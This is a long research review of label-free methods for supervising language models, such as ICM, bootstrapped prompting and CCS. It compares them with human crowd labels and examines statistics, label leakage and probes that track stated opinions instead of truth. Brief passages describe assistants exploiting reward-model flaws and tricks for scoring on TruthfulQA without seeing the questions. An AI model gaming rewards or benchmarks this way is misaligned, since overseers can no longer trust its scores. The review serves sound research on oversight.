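Another option is to remove doubtful labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of a weak model's labels are right and keeps only the most trustworthy. The network's input is the weak model's internal activity, which isn't available for crowd workers, so researchers would have to use other signs of reliability, such as agreement between annotators. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter that kept only the supervisor's most confident labels. It helped when about 60 percent of the labels were right but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent.

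Theoretical work suggests that better training can't remove all the error caused by noisy labels. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyzed training a strong model directly on weak labels and having it improve the labels first. Under their assumptions, some error remains either way, although an ideal method that may be impractical to compute could avoid it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a similar limit, where the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's noise. If these results carry over to human supervisors, a model trained on poor enough human labels could do worse than one trained with a label-free method, even with the best available training.

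### Simple methods that do nearly as well as ICM

The comparison also depends on what the label-free method adds. Shrivastava and colleagues tested parts of ICM separately on Wen and colleagues' datasets. Prompts with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap to gold-label prompts. Fine-tuning on labels produced with those prompts closed 62 to 96 percent of the corresponding gap.

On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example scored within 1 percentage point of prompts with gold labels. Good and bad labels therefore can't be told apart by prompting on this task, so a fair test of crowd labels has to use fine-tuning. Label content mattered more on GSM8K, where random labels gave about 61 percent and gold labels about 68 percent.

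Most of the remaining gap closed when they combined two simple steps:

1. **Bootstrapping.** The model labels some items with no examples in the prompt. Its answers then become the examples for labeling other items, and the process repeats. Two rounds were usually enough.
2. **Consistency.** For each question, the researchers keep "true" for the answer the model rates highest and for any answers that agree with it. They mark the rest "false".

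Together, these steps closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99 percent with fine-tuning. Labeling 1,000 items took about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256. Using only the model's most confident answers as examples added little after the first round. ICM's explicit search for mutually predictable labels therefore seems to contribute little on these tasks. However, bootstrapping may favor such labels indirectly, because the model considers earlier labels when choosing each new one.

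Shrivastava and colleagues' "gold" baseline on Alpaca is probably the same kind of human baseline that ICM beat, because Alpaca's training labels come from one person per item. In fine-tuning, their combined method came close to this baseline but did not exceed it.

More human data could reverse the Alpaca result. ICM led by 2.5 points with 2,048 training items, but more than ten times as many labeled comparisons were available. When Shrivastava and colleagues used larger training sets, fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels improved far more than the label-free methods did. Where the label-free methods collapsed, accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 percent within two passes through the data. Producing the labels once, instead of updating them during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra items still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on training sets this large.

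### Problems with the prompts and with reproducing ICM

A small formatting error may have lowered the scores in the original study. Shrivastava and colleagues found that Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space. Llama models normally treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends in a space usually continues with a number. After "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space it may continue with a distance in kilometers. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random-label accuracy more. ICM's search probably used the same format, so its scores may also have been too low, and the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

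The difference was larger on the blog task. Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75 percent, compared with about 65 percent in the original study, and about 78 percent with gold-label prompts, compared with about 80 percent. They suspect that the prompt format explains part of the difference. With their prompt and no examples, the base model beat the annotators' 60 percent by about 15 points, so beating these annotators is weak evidence for ICM in particular.

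They also tried to reproduce ICM's labels for Alpaca and the blog task using the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 items. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65 percent and then slowly fell to about 60 percent. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak wouldn't be fair, because finding the peak requires the gold labels that the method is supposed to do without.

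Accidental use of the labels during training is an unlikely explanation for ICM's results. Wen and colleagues initially thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on copies of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings on a different base model with separately written code. But the outside attempt failed on both of the public datasets where ICM beat human labels, so those wins need an independent replication before they count as strong evidence.

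### What the human baseline needs

The blog task shows how weak a human baseline can be. Wen and colleagues gave the model 48 examples labeled by people who were right only 53.8 percent of the time on the training items. Even if the errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 such labels on similar items would be right only about 65 percent of the time. A model can learn almost nothing from 48 of them. The experiment shows that these labels were poor, but it doesn't show that human supervision in general would fail.

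Label-free and human-trained models should be compared twice, once trained on the same items and once with each using all the data it can get. In the second comparison, the label-free model can use any number of unlabeled items, and the human-trained model should have every existing human label. If the label-free model leads at 2,000 items and trails at 30,000, its advantage is that it needs fewer labels.

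Collecting several labels per item reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each label has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 22 percent of the time. When unlabeled items are plentiful, researchers may do slightly better by spreading the same number of labels over more items. In the nearest-neighbor example, nine items with one label each give a wrong vote 10 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for three items with three labels each. But researchers can also use repeated labels to identify contested items and unreliable annotators, and then weight the answers instead of counting every vote equally. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes methods for doing this even when each annotator has labeled only some of the items.

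Careful recruitment also matters, because combining labels can't make up for annotators who barely agree. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) collected three labels per example on Amazon Mechanical Turk and measured agreement at 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers who had labeled more examples did better, but still worse than language models.

The human-trained model also needs a noise-tolerant training method, and researchers have to choose its settings without looking at the test labels. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training gave a PGR about 10 percentage points lower than using gold labels. A small set of expert-checked labels could reduce this difference, but the label-free method should then have access to the same set.

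The confidence loss could be adapted for a more informative experiment than comparing two separately trained models. It trains a model only on human labels when α is 0 and only on the model's own answers when α is 1. Researchers could replace the model's own answers with ICM's labels and try several values of α in between. If some mixture beats ICM's labels alone, the human labels contain useful information that ICM missed, even if a model trained only on human labels does worse than one trained only on ICM's.

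## Reading a win when the gold label is a majority vote

On Alpaca, the gold label is the reply that a majority of four crowd workers preferred. No outside record shows which reply was better, so a higher score means only that a model predicts these votes better. ICM's lead on this task is the main evidence that it beats human labels. How much the lead means depends on how consistent the votes are and what the workers were voting on.

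### How much of the lead could be luck

The ICM-trained model scored 68.0 percent and the human-trained model scored 65.5 percent. Both scores are averages over three runs, for which Wen and colleagues report spreads of ± 0.7 and ± 0.6 points. The 2.5-point gap is large compared with these spreads, but the spreads don't measure how much the gap depends on the choice of test items, because all the runs used the same 933. If those items happen to favor one model, they raise its score in every run.

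The standard error can. It is the typical difference between a model's score on these items and its score on an unlimited supply of similar ones:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 933) ≈ 1.5 points

The human-trained model's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the models had been evaluated on separate test sets, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and two equally good models would differ by 2.5 points or more about a quarter of the time.

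However, both models answered the same items, so the gap calls for a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the items on which their answers differed. The two scores don't reveal how many there were, and the number makes a large difference:

| Share of items on which the models differ | Split behind a 23-item lead | Chance of a lead this large between equally good models |
|---|---|---|
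| 10% | 58–35 | 2% |
| 25% | 128–105 | 13% |
| 40% | 198–175 | 23% |

At these scores, two models with unrelated errors would differ on about 44 percent of items. The actual share is probably lower, because both models started from the same base model. Anyone with both models' answers could run the test in minutes.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models by the *AlpacaFarm* team, includes about 650 comparisons with four human votes each. If Wen and colleagues' test items come from this set, some comparisons must appear more than once, probably with the replies in both orders. Judging whether A is better than B also settles whether B is better than A, so a second copy adds little information. If nearly every comparison appears twice, the standard error of each score rises to about 2.2 points.

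### How well one person predicts the vote

AlpacaEval's developers estimated how well a single person does by removing each of the four votes in turn and checking whether it matched the majority of the other three. They scored automatic judges against the same three-vote majorities. The table combines some of their results with Wen and colleagues' scores.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the majority | Measured by |
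|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a tuned prompt | 69.2% | AlpacaEval |
| Model trained on ICM's labels | 68.0% | Wen and colleagues |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | AlpacaEval |
| Model trained on crowd labels | 65.5% | Wen and colleagues |
| Model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 65.2% | Wen and colleagues |
| Always choosing the longer reply | 62.2% | AlpacaEval |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | AlpacaEval |

The two groups of scores come from different sets of items, so gaps of one or two points between them mean little. The number of votes matters less, because a four-vote majority is exactly as easy to predict as a three-vote majority if the workers vote independently and ties are broken at random.

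The human-trained model did about as well as a single crowd worker. This fits the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students trained on preference labels rarely did much better than their supervisors. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored almost the same as the human-trained model, so the lower score isn't specific to human labels.

Always choosing the longer reply achieves about two-thirds of the ICM-trained model's lead over guessing, which would score 50 percent. This shows that length predicts much of what the gold labels measure, though not that the ICM-trained model relies on length. When one reply was clearly longer, the workers chose it 64 percent of the time. AlpacaEval's developers also noticed that workers often favored style over factual accuracy. They suspect that this reflects how they collected the votes more than what people in general want.

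### The highest score a perfect predictor could expect

The 65.7 percent figure also gives a rough ceiling for the task. Call the reply that most of the worker pool would choose the popular reply, and let *p* be the chance that a given worker chooses it. If workers vote independently, the majority of three chooses the popular reply with probability

m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A fourth worker agrees with that majority if both choose the popular reply or both choose the other one:

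agreement = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

If *p* is the same for every comparison, an agreement of 0.657 implies that *p* is about 0.74 and *m* is about 0.83. A model that always chose the popular reply would then score about 83 percent.

The ceiling is much lower if comparisons vary in difficulty. In the extreme case, the workers all agree on some comparisons and are evenly divided on the rest. A worker matches the majority every time on the unanimous comparisons and half the time on the others, so about 31 percent of comparisons must be unanimous for the worker to match 65.7 percent overall (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5). No model can predict how an even split will fall in a small sample of votes, so the best expected score is 65.7 percent, the same as for one worker.

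Any other mix of easy and hard comparisons gives a ceiling between 65.7 and 83 percent. The lower end is unlikely, because GPT-4 scored 69.2 percent, and when AlpacaEval's developers took the majority of four GPT-4 answers, that majority matched the four-person majority 71.6 percent of the time. The upper end is also unlikely, because comparisons surely differ in difficulty. Some of the pairs that *AlpacaFarm* collected for training differed only in punctuation. A ceiling in the 70s seems most plausible.

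The individual votes could narrow this down. If all comparisons are equally hard, about 30 percent should have unanimous votes and 22 percent should be tied. If every comparison is either clear or evenly divided, about 40 percent should be unanimous and 26 percent tied. AlpacaEval has published its votes, so researchers could count them.

The ceiling calculations above assume that ties are broken at random. Excluding tied comparisons would raise the two extremes from 66 and 83 percent to about 71 and 93 percent, because it would remove the votes that are hardest to predict.

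If the ceiling is 83 percent, the formula for independent errors converts the scores of 68.0 and 65.5 percent into 77 and 73 percent. These figures estimate how often each model chose the popular reply, compared with 74 percent for one worker. If the ceiling is near 70 percent, the ICM-trained model would be close to the best possible score. Under either ceiling, the scores measure how well the model predicts which reply is popular.

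### Predicting the average annotator

A model can beat every annotator at this task without having any information that they lack. Suppose that 70 percent of workers prefer reply A in every comparison, and that different workers make up the other 30 percent each time. A model that has learned to predict what most workers prefer always chooses A, so it matches the majority of three votes 78 percent of the time. A fourth worker matches that majority only 61 percent of the time, because each worker sometimes prefers the other reply.

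GPT-4's lead over individual workers has a similar explanation. AlpacaEval splits disagreement into variance and bias. Variance is how often one answer differs from the majority of other answers from the same source, and it was 34.3 percent for people and 14.6 percent for GPT-4. Bias is how often the majority of a judge's answers differs from the majority of human answers, and it was 28.4 percent for GPT-4 and is zero for people by definition. Despite its bias, GPT-4 predicted the human majority better than a single person did because its answers varied less.

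Some of the measured bias is noise, since four votes don't always show what most workers would choose. The rest could come from GPT-4's mistakes, the workers' mistakes or differences in taste, and the votes can't distinguish between these causes.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proved a related result. Their test compares a model with each annotator in turn:

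1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Use a paired test to compare how often each side did at least as well as the other, allowing the model a small handicap because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

A model provably gets the best possible result in this comparison by always predicting the majority vote. A model that flags a factual error most annotators missed would do worse. The test suits its purpose of deciding whether a model can replace a paid annotator, but it can't show that a model is more accurate than the annotators as a group.

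The handicap also makes a pass weaker than a win, because a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The handicap is 10 percentage points when the annotators are crowd workers and 20 points when they are experts.

Even so, none of the six models passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like Alpaca, in which three experts judged pairs of conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68 percent of the time, the same rate as the ICM-trained model on Alpaca, but didn't win against any of the three experts. A score of 68 percent can therefore be better or worse than human performance, depending on who the humans are and how much they agree.

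The original test requires the same annotators to label a large share of the items, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. On its agreement scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 95 of 201 cases when each used its best prompt.

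On MultiPref, another collection of preferences between replies, agreement among the human labels was 0.28. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing it with GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered agreement to 0.24. So a model can be closer to the group's shared preferences than a typical human labeler is, or further from them.

AlpacaEval's figure of 65.7 percent corresponds to agreement of about 0.23 to 0.31 on this scale, if each reply position wins about equally often. That is just above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

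The test works well when there is a right answer and people usually find it. One of the datasets contains small photographs with known classes, which the average annotator labeled correctly 94 percent of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the annotators, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreeing with the group is a good sign of being right about these photographs, but not about questions where people share a misconception. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test based on human labels.

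### Whether disagreement is error

A worker who votes against the majority may have misread the replies or may want something different from a chatbot. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied how much disagreement comes from the items themselves. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, with questions such as whether a text used moral rhetoric. The three researchers labeled the texts independently, without discussing hard cases, and 13 language models labeled them using the same written rules.

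On the same scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' agreement with one another averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where they agreed most and 0.28 in the other seven. Every model except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as much, averaging 0.47 to 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 to 0.44 in the second.

They then set one researcher's labels aside and checked whether the other two agreed on each text. In the more reliable studies, the models matched those labels about 89 percent of the time when the other two researchers agreed and 66 percent when they didn't. A careless mistake by one of those two would not have affected the third researcher or the models, so most of the difference must come from the texts or the rules.

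A difficult text can still have one right answer, so this alone doesn't show that the disagreements were legitimate. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers rewrote one task's rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, then labeled the same texts again. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so much of the original disagreement had come from unclear rules. Several models also reached 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the smaller ones got worse.

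The researchers' own improvement may be overstated because they wrote the new rules and had already seen the texts, but that can't explain why the models improved. Still, this was a single task, and clearer rules can also raise agreement by arbitrarily requiring one of two reasonable readings.

Crowd workers had trouble with the same texts and also made other errors. Nakamura and colleagues found that the 165 workers they recruited consistently agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Some of the workers who voted on Alpaca probably made mistakes too, while others gave different but reasonable answers to an ambiguous question.

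Alpaca's question was ambiguous. *AlpacaFarm* asked workers to consider whether a reply was helpful, natural, accurate and to their taste, and then to decide according to their "own preference", but gave no rule for choosing between an accurate reply and a more enjoyable one. Its instructions didn't list harmlessness, while Wen and colleagues' prompt asked the model which reply was more helpful and harmless. If the votes come from *AlpacaFarm*, the model and the workers answered slightly different questions.

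Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when some items have no single answer, researchers calculate the result with all the ambiguous items counted one way, then with all of them counted the other way, and report the range. The same could be done with Alpaca by treating tied votes as ambiguous. If 22 percent of the 933 items are tied (about 205) and the two models differ on a quarter of these, about 51 items could count for either model. That is more than twice ICM's 23-item lead, so the range could easily include a win for the human-trained model.

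Splitting the lead by how annotators voted would also help explain it. If most of the lead came from unanimous comparisons, the human-trained model would be missing preferences that nearly everyone shares, which would be a real weakness. A lead that came mostly from tied comparisons would depend on how Wen and colleagues settled the ties.

### The reward model and chat assistant experiments

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on the data that Anthropic uses to train its assistants. This is a harder test than Alpaca because the human labels are better. In the first version of the paper, they used nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labeled about 6,000 of them, and a reward model trained on those labels labeled the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the full set and a separate one on human labels.

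RewardBench is a set of reply pairs in which one reply is marked as better. The ICM-trained reward model chose the marked reply 75.0 percent of the time, and the human-trained one chose it 72.2 percent of the time. Each reward model was then used to train an assistant from the same base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with reinforcement learning. The assistant trained with ICM's reward model won 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons with the other.

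Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92 percent of comparisons with the human-trained assistant. Wen and colleagues expected this because the released model had far more training. The experiment shows that the method can run on production data, but it doesn't show which labels would produce the better assistant after full training.

The later version of the paper gives a more mixed picture. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet only tied with its human-trained counterpart. The new RewardBench results help explain why:

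| Training data | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM's labels, 512 comparisons | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| ICM's labels, 5,000 comparisons | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Human labels, 512 comparisons | 15.2 percent below ICM with 5,000 | 6 percent below ICM with 5,000 |
| Human labels, 5,000 comparisons | Slightly below ICM with 5,000 | Above ICM with 5,000 |

ICM's largest wins are against human-trained models that had about a tenth as much data. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the human-trained model scored 6 percent below ICM's 0.79, which is about 0.73 or 0.74, depending on whether the difference is in percentage points or relative. ICM scored about the same with 512 comparisons, so the extra data explains its lead. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.60 for human labels, so ICM was ahead even with equal data.

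The wins with unequal amounts of data support a claim about cost, since unlabeled comparisons are cheap, but they don't show that ICM's labels are more accurate.

With 5,000 comparisons each, human labels beat ICM on the stronger model. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these parts, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. Wen and colleagues find this result unsurprising, because ICM is limited to what the model already knows. They still expect label-free methods to win once models are broadly better than people at the tasks. The stronger of these two models benefited more from human labels, so the results don't show a trend in that direction, but two models are too few to rule one out.

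### What the judge of the assistants learned from people

Wen and colleagues' paper used a production reward model to judge between the two assistants. The first version used the one Anthropic had built to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later version used the one for Claude 4 Opus. These reward models were presumably trained at least partly on human preferences. If so, the judge that favored the assistant trained "without human labels" had itself been trained on human labels.

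The judge could favor either assistant. It probably learned from data similar to the human-trained reward model's, so the two may make the same errors. That would help the human-trained assistant and make ICM's 60 percent more impressive. But the judge may also reward a style that the ICM-trained assistant happened to use more often.

Length is an obvious candidate, and its effect can be large. When AlpacaEval compared a model with itself and changed only the instructions, asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50 to 64 percent, and asking for concise replies lowered it to 23 percent. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic's reward models may be less sensitive to length, but a difference in length could still explain a 60 percent win rate. AlpacaEval now estimates what the win rate would be if both replies were equally long, and the same correction could be applied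 to the comparison between the two assistants.

More consistent labels are another possible explanation. In *AlpacaFarm*'s experiments, assistants trained on human preferences improved at first, then got worse as they began to exploit flaws in the reward model. Assistants trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt didn't decline this way. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent human labels may have made the reward model less accurate. ICM selects labels that fit together, so its reward model may have avoided some of this problem even if ICM's individual labels were no better than the human ones.

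Consistent labels alone don't make human judges prefer an assistant, though. AlpacaFarm trained one assistant on crowd workers' preferences and another on GPT-4's, then had crowd workers compare each with the same reference model. The assistant trained on human preferences won 55 percent of the time, and the other won 50 percent. The human labels were noisier, but they came from the same kind of people as the judges.

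A production reward model falls between these two kinds of judge. Its answers are consistent, but it probably learned many of its standards from people. If the people who labeled its training data overlooked a certain kind of factual error, the model may miss it too, and an assistant would get no credit for avoiding it. The 60 percent win and the later tie therefore show how well each assistant met Anthropic's existing standards for a good reply, but they can't show whether ICM taught either assistant to recognize something the human labelers had missed.

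## Checking for leaked labels and for patterns other than truth

Even when the gold labels are accurate, a label-free method can score well without finding the truth. Information about the labels may have reached it indirectly (leakage), or it may have learned another pattern that happens to match the labels on that test.

### How consistency groups can give labels away

According to Wen and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA is that two different answers cannot both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments used a stronger rule, built from the gold labels. Answers to the same question had to get the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. The rule therefore gave the method information about which answers belonged together, but not about which group was true.

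Their example asks which is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are listed as false answers. The first three are easy to reject because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is harder to reject, because it is presumably false only if Istanbul, which is larger but partly in Asia, counts as a European city.

Suppose that a model judges each answer separately and gives them a 2, 5, 10 and 70 percent chance of being true, in that order. Multiplying the chances of the individual labels gives a rough measure of how well each labeling fits the model's own judgment:

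| Labeling | Fit with the model's judgment | Allowed by the stated rule | Allowed by the label-based groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Saint Petersburg true | 0.59 | Yes | No |
| All four false (correct) | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| All four true | 0.00007 | No | Yes |

Under the stated rule, the model would keep its mistake about Saint Petersburg. The groups rule out that labeling, so the labels of the three easy answers determine the label of the hard one. Shrivastava and colleagues add that the four answers contradict one another, so labels that mark them all true may be hard for a model to predict, which would make the correct labeling even more likely to be chosen.

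The groups don't always help. Shrivastava and colleagues' simple method marks the group with the single highest-rated answer as true. If that answer were Saint Petersburg, all four labels would be wrong.

Two results suggest that this leak was not the main reason for ICM's high score. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately without any consistency rule. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a model on zero-shot answers that they had corrected using the groups, and it still scored lower on TruthfulQA than a model trained on gold labels. But ICM finished only 1.1 points behind gold labels, so even a moderate boost from the leak could be why it roughly matched them rather than clearly trailing.

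Wen and colleagues repeated their experiments on copies of the data without labels, but this wouldn't have removed the leak if the copies still recorded the groups. A stricter check is to scramble the gold labels at the start and rerun every later step with the same random choices. If the method's labels change, some information about the gold labels is reaching the method.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) proves that one technique passes a version of this check. The technique compares a model's internal activity on pairs of statements, one true and one false, and finds the main line along which the activity differs. Swapping which statement counts as true doesn't change the line, only which end means "true". However, the paper points out that someone had to know the facts to write the pairs. The blog task has a similar dependence, because researchers must know each author's gender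 to pair a post by a man with one by a woman.

### Choices made by looking at the test score

Labels can also leak when researchers use the test score to make decisions. For example, stopping Shrivastava and colleagues' rerun of ICM on Alpaca at its peak score would have required gold labels.

The same applies to choosing a method's settings. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good settings on Alpaca's 933 test items. If the resulting models make unrelated errors, the best score will be almost 3 points above the average by luck, which is more than ICM's lead over crowd labels. In practice, the models' errors would probably overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

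Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the earlier label-free method that ICM outperformed, has a built-in version of this problem. It finds a line in the model's internal activity but doesn't determine which end means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried both directions and reported the higher accuracy in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This uses very little information about the labels, but it can turn a score of 30 percent into 70 percent. Even pure guessing on 400 test items would average 52 percent if scored this way. The paper also describes a way to choose the direction without labels, using claims joined by "and".

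When Wen and colleagues tested CCS, they chose the best direction and the best layer of the model. CCS scored 67 percent on GSM8K, 63 percent on TruthfulQA and 53 percent on Alpaca. If eight layers produced independent guesses on Alpaca, the best layer and direction would also average about 53 percent, so CCS may have found nothing there. Choosing the best direction and layer helped CCS, so it can't explain ICM's lead over CCS.

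### What people still supply

One person who tried to replicate ICM said in a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement that the consistency rules and the words naming the task, such as "helpfulness", seemed to matter most. People supply both, but naming the task doesn't leak labels, because the words don't reveal which of two replies is better.

Prompts can also contain hints about how a test was built. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tried three prompts on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Label-free methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better with prompts that asked for literal answers free of common myths. That instruction is useful for TruthfulQA because the test is built around such myths. Only the test score showed which prompt was best.

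Lao recommends that researchers state which parts of a method depend on human choices. This would help because a method with a label-free part may still use labels elsewhere. For example, *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses no benchmark labels to find how a model's internal activity changes with the wording of an instruction, but it then removes those changes from a predictor trained on benchmark labels. Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes its search for coherent answers as unsupervised but the full training process as semi-supervised.

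### Answering TruthfulQA without seeing the questions

The wording of a test can also give away its answers. In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, each question has one correct option and several wrong ones. An earlier critique of this format worked through 256 questions and found two simple tricks:

- **Rule out answers that imply another answer.** One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. "Smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct option.
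- **Pick the odd one out.** If five options predict that something will happen to a person who stares at their reflection in a lake, and one says that nothing will, the last is probably correct.

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Ruling out answers that imply another, then guessing | 57.1% |
| Picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Using whichever trick leaves fewer options, in theory | 79.6% |
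| The same combination, carried out by a language model | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60% |

The language model in the fifth row never saw the questions. Another researcher later pointed out a small logical mistake in the analysis, so the theoretical figure may be slightly too high.

TruthfulQA's developers replied that models don't seem to use these tricks much. They made a new version with one correct and one incorrect option per question, where neither trick should help. Scores on the two versions were closely related, and nearly all models did better on the new one, although they should have done worse if the extra options gave them clues. The higher scores are weak evidence, because guessing scores 50 percent with two options, so a model could lose the help of the tricks and still score higher. The developers recommend the new version in case future models exploit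 the old one, but the critic notes that later work found ways to game the new version too.

In ICM, the model classifies one answer at a time instead of choosing from a list. But the prompt also contains other labeled items, which can include other answers to the same question, so the model may detect paraphrases.

A method could also score well on TruthfulQA by recognizing a single answer's tone, because true answers on this test are usually more cautious than false ones. When the person who tried to replicate ICM asked the model to explain its TruthfulQA labels, it described one group as scientifically supported or carefully qualified statements and the other as myths and exaggerations. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it chose its labels, but researchers could test whether it relied on tone by rewriting true answers bluntly and false ones cautiously.

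### Why consistency doesn't identify truth

CCS starts from the idea that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it records the model's internal activity on two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It subtracts the average activity for each kind of text, so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves matter less. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity and gives each text a probability of being true, by minimizing

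loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot prompting and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS scored 83.8 percent, slightly higher than before. So CCS can still find the right answer in a model's internal activity when the model's output is wrong.

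But the loss doesn't mention truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Take the property of containing the letter "z". If a question has a "z", set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0, and if it doesn't, set them the other way round. The loss is 0 every time. The proof shows that such solutions exist, not that training will find them, so they ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice:

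- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Label-free methods fell to 50 percent accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly instead.
- **A stated opinion.** They added a character called Alice, who said at random that each review was positive or negative. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's.
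- **An implied opinion.** In a task about identifying the topic of a text, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while performing well on other topics. Two other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than what Alice believed. Either way, it did not detect the model's knowledge about the review.

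They predicted that later methods would have the same problem, because a language model needs to represent what different groups of people believe in order to predict their writing. These beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. More consistency rules would exclude random words but might not exclude a person's whole outlook.

Wen and colleagues say that ICM addresses this objection through mutual predictability. Mutual predictability excludes patterns the model can't learn from examples, but an opinion stated in every prompt is very easy to learn. Suppose the model can predict each of 100 labels with 80 percent confidence when they follow the truth and 99 percent when they follow the opinion. The mutual predictability scores are then −22.3 and −1.0, respectively. If neither set contains contradictions, ICM scores the labels that follow the opinion higher.

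The poem experiment shows the opposite problem: the intended pattern isn't salient enough. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and marked that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as expected, because neither the prompt nor ordinary ideas about good poetry would lead a model to favor poems that mention the sun. Adding the preference to the prompt would probably solve the task, but then a person would be providing the information that had come from the labels.

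### Testing methods where truth is not the most salient pattern

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on more realistic data. They included bootstrapped prompting but not ICM. Bootstrapped prompting takes less compute, and Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it performs about as well as ICM. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS, other probes, and easy-to-hard methods trained on the easy labeled task of comparing numbers.

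**Professor's opinion.** The methods had to choose which of two solutions to each GSM8K problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence that began "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In separate tests, adding unusual punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense changed it by less than 2 points. The researchers suspect the professor's opinion did more harm because it was more salient to the model.

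Some of the loss may be sensible deference, because a person unsure of the answer might reasonably trust a professor too, and a single prompt didn't show that the opinion was random. But the result still shows that these methods can't separate what a model works out from what someone has told it.

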